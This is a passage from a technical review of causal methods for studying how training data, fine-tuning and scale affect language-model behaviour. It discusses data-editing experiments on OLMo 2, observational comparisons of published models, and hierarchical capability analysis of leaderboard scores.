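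The same models allow a rough check by retraining. A string ranked 20,000th has its own token in the 32,000-token vocabulary but not in the 8,000-token one, so a researcher could compare its probability in the two models. But switching vocabularies also changes thousands of other tokens, which could affect the result.

### Editing documents and resuming training

Researchers can now test some effects of training data directly without repeating a whole training run. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, edited the documents that came next in training, and resumed training with everything else unchanged. They did this for the 1-billion and 7-billion parameter models, in windows of 500 and 150 steps.

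Repeating a training window with exactly the same data gave slightly different models, which the researchers attribute to the way training is spread across processors. They therefore ran each condition three or five times and compared the edited runs with reruns on the original data. Comparing with reruns also avoids a selection problem. The researchers chose facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of the window, and some of those answers were partly due to luck, so even a rerun on unedited data would get some of them wrong.

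For simple facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens", researchers replaced every document in a window of training data that mentioned both the subject and the object, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, 17% to 44% of the total, the model failed to learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

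They also moved documents that mentioned both names from the next window into the current one. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts earlier.

Harder questions often have no pair of names to search for, so for three multiple-choice benchmarks the researchers used BM25, a keyword search method, to find the thousand most relevant documents for each question. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed or added such documents.

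| Benchmark | Model | Questions learned in this window: documents removed | Questions learned later: documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1B | 89.8% → 76.0% | 21.3% → 29.1% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7B | 84.8% → 46.8% | 13.6% → 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1B | 88.7% → 70.2% | 15.2% → 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7B | 78.0% → 65.3% | 14.9% → 34.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 1B | 89.8% → 48.3% | 20.4% → 47.1% |
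| SciQ (science) | 7B | 80.6% → 50.6% | 11.9% → 59.4% |

All six removals lowered accuracy, but never to the level of guessing, about 25%. Removing documents found by a search based on similarity of meaning had smaller effects. Imprecise searches may be part of the reason. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified between 10% and 61% of sampled matches as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the benchmark and the search method.

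The remaining case is gender stereotypes. In sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", a biased model identifies whom the pronoun refers to more accurately when the pronoun's gender matches the stereotype of the profession. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant professions, which changed less than 1% of the tokens. The bias shrank in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. The tests used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences, so the size of the change is uncertain.

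The results agree in direction with observational studies that link co-occurrence to correct answers. They don't confirm the size of the 2022 estimates, because the two studies measure different things. Removing documents that mention both Paris and France also removes sentences that state which country Paris is the capital of. The lower accuracy therefore shows that such documents help a model learn the fact, but not that the model ignores meaning and picks the country that appears most often with Paris. The edits also covered short windows early in training, so documents from earlier windows may have supplied some of the same information, and documents from later windows could make up for what the edits removed.

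Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, also found that removing co-occurrences is not enough to remove a fact. They continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had deleted information about 500 facts. Deleting only the sentences that contained both subject and object removed 0.61% of the Persian tokens but left part of the signal. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned a subject, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. For comparison, they trained another model on text from which they had deleted a similar amount at random, keeping every sentence about the facts.

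Accuracy also depended on how the wrong answers were chosen. When they are chosen at random, a model can use a Persian name to guess that the person was born in an Iranian city. Accuracy was much lower when the wrong answers were other Iranian cities. An observational study that used random wrong answers could count such guesses as knowledge.

### Comparing observational estimates with new training runs

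Two studies from 2026 combine observational analysis with experiments on the same phenomenon. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model that relies on name frequency will choose France, which the training text mentions about three times as often as Brazil. For each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to predict the model's choices from how often each name had appeared, the order of the names in the question, and the true values being compared. They measured each factor's importance by how much the regression's accuracy fell without it.

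Ordinary text mentions larger countries more often, so the effect of frequency is hard to separate from the effect of actual size. The correlation between size and number of mentions is 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Chan and colleagues therefore trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on text that mentioned all countries about equally often. Models trained on ordinary text went through an early phase of choosing the more frequent name. This phase was much weaker with balanced text, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers also balanced the example comparisons they had added to the training data. Frequency in the training text is therefore a cause of the early preference for frequent names.

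They then applied the same regression to OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, without changing any training data. The phases appeared in the same order as in the small models trained on ordinary text (frequency, then position, then the correct comparison), though some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes. This supports using the regression to detect the habit in larger models, but nobody retrained those models on balanced text to measure the effect's size there.

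*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines why language models assign a lower probability to "She donated the library the books" than to "She donated the books to the library". One theory is that hearing the usual form often makes the alternative seem wrong. Another is that hearing the verb often, in any form, makes people reluctant to use it in new ways. Across 14 models, the dominance of the usual form had a partial correlation of 0.72 with the models' preference, after adjusting for the verb's overall frequency. Overall frequency had a partial correlation of 0.24 after adjusting for the dominance of the usual form.

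They then ran an experiment on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They trained it further on 5,000 sentences in which they had changed how often ten verbs appeared in each form, and measured how much its preference for the usual form changed.

| Change in the extra training data | Change in preference (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
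| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Other verbs, balanced data | +0.03 |

The signs of the effects agree with the correlations, but some of the sizes are hard to explain. Tripling the unusual form weakened the preference less than making the two forms equal did, though it should have weakened it more. Guo and colleagues point out that the model had already seen the usual form far more often, which may explain why the preference was easier to strengthen than to weaken. The same sentences may also affect a finished model differently than they would have during its original training.

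None of these studies calculates both an adjusted observational estimate and an experimental effect for the same quantity in the same model. Agreement on direction is useful but not guaranteed. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues did measure the same quantity both ways in artificial languages, and the observational data gave the wrong direction for rare symbols.

OLMo 2 would allow the same comparison for factual answers. A researcher could first calculate the subject-object effect from the counts and predictions at one checkpoint, then resume training with added sentences that make each subject's second most frequent object its most frequent one without stating any new facts. If the observational estimate were 18 points and the model chose the previously most frequent object only 2 points less often after this training, most of the estimate would have come from something other than the counts.

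## Comparing published language models

Developers have trained hundreds of language models that most researchers could never afford to train, and benchmark scores for many of them are public. Researchers can compile these models into a table, one row per model, with few resources. König and colleagues list studies that have used such tables to predict performance from scale, improve the mix of training data and estimate benchmark scores from a few questions. Most of these studies fit a statistical model to the recorded features and use no causal method.

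### A graph for the share of code

Suppose a developer wants to know how the share of computer code in the training text affects a model's score on a reasoning benchmark. A causal graph for this question needs at least four variables besides the code share and the score:

- scale, meaning the number of parameters and training tokens
- release date
- developer skill, which covers everything from cleaning data to choosing a learning rate
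- undisclosed data, such as text that resembles the benchmark's questions

Model size, release year and the development team's skill may each be related to the share of code in a model's training data. Developers may choose a different data mix for larger models, preferences about training data change from year to year, and a skilled team may choose both a better mix and a better learning rate.

| Back-door path | Recorded variable that closes it |
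|---|---|
| code share ← scale → score | Parameters and tokens |
| code share ← release date → undisclosed data → score | Release date |
| code share ← developer skill → score | None |
| code share ← developer skill → undisclosed data → score | None |

Adjusting for scale alone can also open a path. Release date and developer skill both affect scale, so scale is a collider on the path code share ← release date → scale ← developer skill → score. Adjusting for release date as well closes this path.

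The developer's name is public and could serve as a proxy for skill, with models compared only within families. However, models from one family usually share a data mixture, so their code share hardly varies. Comparing models from different families provides that variation but reintroduces differences in skill.

Fine-tuning is easier to deal with, because researchers can test base models, which have had only their initial training. If the scores came from chat versions, the developer's skill at fine-tuning would open another path between the training choice and the scores.

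Undisclosed data is a serious problem because it can have a large effect on scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that ranks training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, and reports that choosing data this way improves performance. If a developer did something similar without disclosing it, an outsider might credit the higher score to the code.

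König and colleagues describe a remedy used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who fine-tuned every model in their sample on data relevant to the benchmark. This gives all the models some of the same preparation, and the results showed that such training explains much of the apparent progress of newer models. However, the comparison then measures how well a model adapts to the test rather than what it learned in its original training.

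### Predicting scores from 92 models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It records each model's architecture, such as its number of layers and type of layer normalisation, and its training data, including the number of tokens and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

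Many developers don't publish the share of their training data that falls into each category. Liu and colleagues therefore had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and used a classifier to sort the texts into the same categories. Among models whose training data shares were known, the share of web text in a model's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in its training data.

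They then trained XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict each model's benchmark scores. They started with only the parameter and token counts and repeatedly added the feature that reduced the error most. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on models left out of the fitting.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens | With added features |
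|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The added features reduced the error by 3% to 28% across all the benchmarks. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the procedure kept a feature only if it lowered the error on these models. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds and obtained p-values as low as 3 × 10⁻²². Every seed used the same 92 models, so these p-values show that the improvement holds across different splits of those models, but not that it would recur with new ones.

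The analysis used SHAP values, which measure how much each feature moves a prediction up or down, to see which features mattered. A larger share of code in the training data was associated with better scores on HumanEval and worse scores on several language tasks, including Lambada. The best compromise seemed to be 15% to 25% code. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural choices unrelated to scale mattered less.

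SHAP values describe the predictor, whose inputs include architecture and data but not developer skill or release date. If skilled developers preferred 20% code, the predictor would predict better performance for models trained on 20% code even if code had no effect. Training on more code also makes a model generate more code, so the features taken from generated text are consequences of the treatment, and including them can hide part of its effect.

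Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that causal claims require experiments, though in one heading they call too much code "harmful" to language tasks. They also acknowledge that their data probably reflect time effects and developers' choices about which models to release.

The researchers tested two of the findings by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of data. The results largely agreed with the predictions that about 8% code is best for language tasks alone and that 15% to 25% is a good compromise between language and programming. TruthfulQA accuracy fell as the share of web text rose, as predicted, but a more sensitive measure based on the model's loss was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%.

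These runs are much better causal evidence than the SHAP values, because Liu and colleagues set the mixtures themselves. But each model trained on only 10 billion tokens, while some of the 92 published models trained on trillions. The best share of code could change with scale, and the agreement between the small runs and the larger published models is only indirect evidence that it doesn't.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests modeling the data mixture as a continuous treatment and adjusting for data sources and the training context. A laboratory with complete internal logs might be able to do this, but outsiders usually lack the necessary records.

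### Inferring an order of capabilities

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) draws causal conclusions from published scores by making stronger assumptions. It uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Most of these models are fine-tuned from a few base models, and the causal analysis covers more than 1,500 of them.

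The question is whether improving one capability improves another. A strong base model raises the scores of its fine-tuned versions on every benchmark, so it is a common cause of all their capabilities. Jin and colleagues therefore analyse the versions of each base model separately. They assume that a few hidden capabilities z determine the benchmark scores x:

x = Gz

zᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼzⱼ + noiseᵢ, summing over the capabilities j that affect i

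Three capabilities account for about 97% of the variation in scores across the leaderboard. The matrix G, which converts capabilities into scores, must be the same for every base model, and so must the order in which capabilities affect each other. The weights w may differ between base models, and these differences make it possible to identify the order.

Suppose, in an invented example, that one benchmark measures general problem solving g and another measures instruction following i. Fine-tuning recipes affect each capability through independent noise, and g also affects i, with a weight of 0.5 for base model A and 2 for base model B. The independent influences behind the scores are then

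base model A: g and i − 0.5g

base model B: g and i − 2g

The expression for g is the same for both base models, while the expression for i changes, so g comes first. If instruction following came first, the expression for i would stay the same instead. If the weight were 0.5 for both base models, neither expression would change, and the order couldn't be inferred from the scores.

The full algorithm, Hierarchical Component Analysis, applies this idea to six benchmarks and three capabilities:

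1. For each base model, find three combinations of the scores that are statistically independent. This step works only if the noise is not normally distributed.
2. Find a combination that is the same for every base model, apart from its scale. This measures the first capability.
3. Remove the first capability from the remaining combinations and look for a match again. This gives the second capability, and repeating the step gives the third.
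4. Because the independent combinations come in no particular order, try every ordering for every base model, and keep the one that fits best. With four base models there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possibilities.

The first capability closely tracked BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, so Jin and colleagues interpret it as general problem solving. The second tracked IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. The third was almost identical to the score on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. The inferred order is therefore general problem solving, then instruction following, then mathematics.

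### How far the order can be trusted

The method assumes that, among versions of one base model, no hidden variable affects two capabilities. This is doubtful, because a skilled fine-tuner may collect good training examples for both instruction following and mathematics. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that information about a model's contributor accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores on the same leaderboard, more than architecture does. It warns against treating this figure as the contributor's causal effect, since it also reflects documentation and unrecorded differences in training. Still, the result suggests that the base model is not the only common cause.

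Hardy and colleagues add that many entries are not independent, because people fine-tune, merge and compress each other's models. They also compared six possible structures for the capabilities behind the scores. One of the best had a general capability and a separate one for each benchmark, with no effects between them, so instruction following does not affect mathematics in that structure. Their analysis shows that quite different structures can describe these scores well. It doesn't refute the order that Jin and colleagues found, because it pooled all the base models.

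The choice of base models also affected the result. Jin and colleagues began with the eight most common ones and dropped three whose scores had a different pattern of variation. They then dropped a fourth, Qwen2-7B, because the causal model fitted better without it. They limit their causal conclusions to the remaining four: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Adding two smaller base models changed the first capability into a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. Removing models that fine-tuning had made worse, instead of adding any, worsened the fit. It also made the weight of that link, previously positive for all four base models, negative for some of them.

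Even with unlimited data, the algorithm can't separate a capability from those before it in the order. The capability it labels mathematics could be mathematics plus any fixed amount of instruction following. Jin and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by making each capability match a single benchmark as closely as possible. The records can show that the link to mathematics is stronger for Qwen than for Llama, but the link's absolute size depends on this matching.

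The name "instruction following" is also too narrow for what the capability measures. In its formula, a point on MATH has a weight of 0.77, not far below the 0.93 for a point on IFEval, so some association with mathematics is expected from the calculation itself.

Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test by fine-tuning base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measuring the change in the other scores. In their graphs, the link from instruction following to mathematics has a weight of 0.27 for Llama-3-8B, 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. The predictions in the last column are these weights multiplied by the change in the instruction-following capability.

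| Base model | IFEval | MATH Lvl 5 | Rise in MATH predicted by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 12 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | 11 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | Not in the graph |

Jin and colleagues see the results as support for the link. The Qwen models improved at mathematics and the Llama model didn't, which is consistent with the stronger link for Qwen. But the improvements were less than half of what the graph predicts. One possible reason is that the models practised on IFEval's own prompts, which may have raised their IFEval scores more than their general ability to follow instructions and so made the predicted improvements too large.

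Other instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard did better at mathematics than their base models. Those based on Qwen2.5-14B, for example, averaged 55%, against 29% for the base model, even though Jin and colleagues left out versions specialised in mathematics. This is weaker evidence for the link, because the instruction data for these models may have included some mathematics.

The evidence that general problem solving comes first is even weaker. Fine-tuning on BBH barely raised the BBH score, so Jin and colleagues could not measure how a large change in it would affect the other capabilities. They suggest that general problem solving depends mainly on the computing power used in the original training.

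### The effect of fine-tuning itself

Jin and colleagues also use the leaderboard to estimate how fine-tuning affects each score. They compare fine-tuned models with base models and apply the back-door formula, adjusting only for the computing power used in pretraining.

| Benchmark | Estimated effect of fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|
| IFEval | +13.9 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | +3.7 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | +1.6 |
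| BBH | −0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | −4.4 |

These estimates assume that people fine-tune different base models in similar ways. If people who want a good mathematics model tend to choose Qwen because it gains the most, the estimate for mathematics will be too high for the average base model. Jin and colleagues give this example and say the assumption is hard to justify. Computing power also only partly substitutes for the base model, since two base models trained with the same amount can differ in their training data.

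An experiment can separate the effects of the base model from those of fine-tuning by fine-tuning each of two base models on each of two sets of instruction data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used this design with OLMo-7B and T5-11B to study cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The published versions of these models differ in both pretraining and instruction data, so comparing them directly would not show which one causes a difference in bias. The experiment was feasible because the base models, instruction data and training recipes are all public, and because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining.

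### The effect of scale

Comparisons within a family are more useful for estimating the effect of scale than the effect of the share of code, because developers often release several sizes of the same model. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning across languages, compares open models from several families at several sizes. It estimates the effect of scale within each family, where the architecture, tokenizer and mix of pretraining data stay the same.

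Even models in the same family may differ in more than their number of parameters. According to figures that Jin and colleagues compiled, the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 9-billion model on 8 trillion, and the 27-billion model on 13 trillion. Comparing these models gives only the combined effect of more parameters and more data, much as with the laboratory that always used 20 tokens per parameter.

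The effect of scale also differs between groups of models. Hardy and colleagues fitted a line relating leaderboard scores to the logarithm of model size, and let its slope vary with architecture, benchmark, contributor and type of fine-tuning. They measure the reliability of the average slope β by

β² / (β² + variance of the slope between groups)

The reliability was 0.53, meaning that the slope's standard deviation across groups was about 94% of its average. A developer who used the average to predict the benefit of a larger model could therefore be badly wrong about a particular benchmark or family. The relationship was much more stable, with a reliability of 0.97, when Hardy and colleagues replaced the raw scores with an estimate of general capability based on answers to individual questions.
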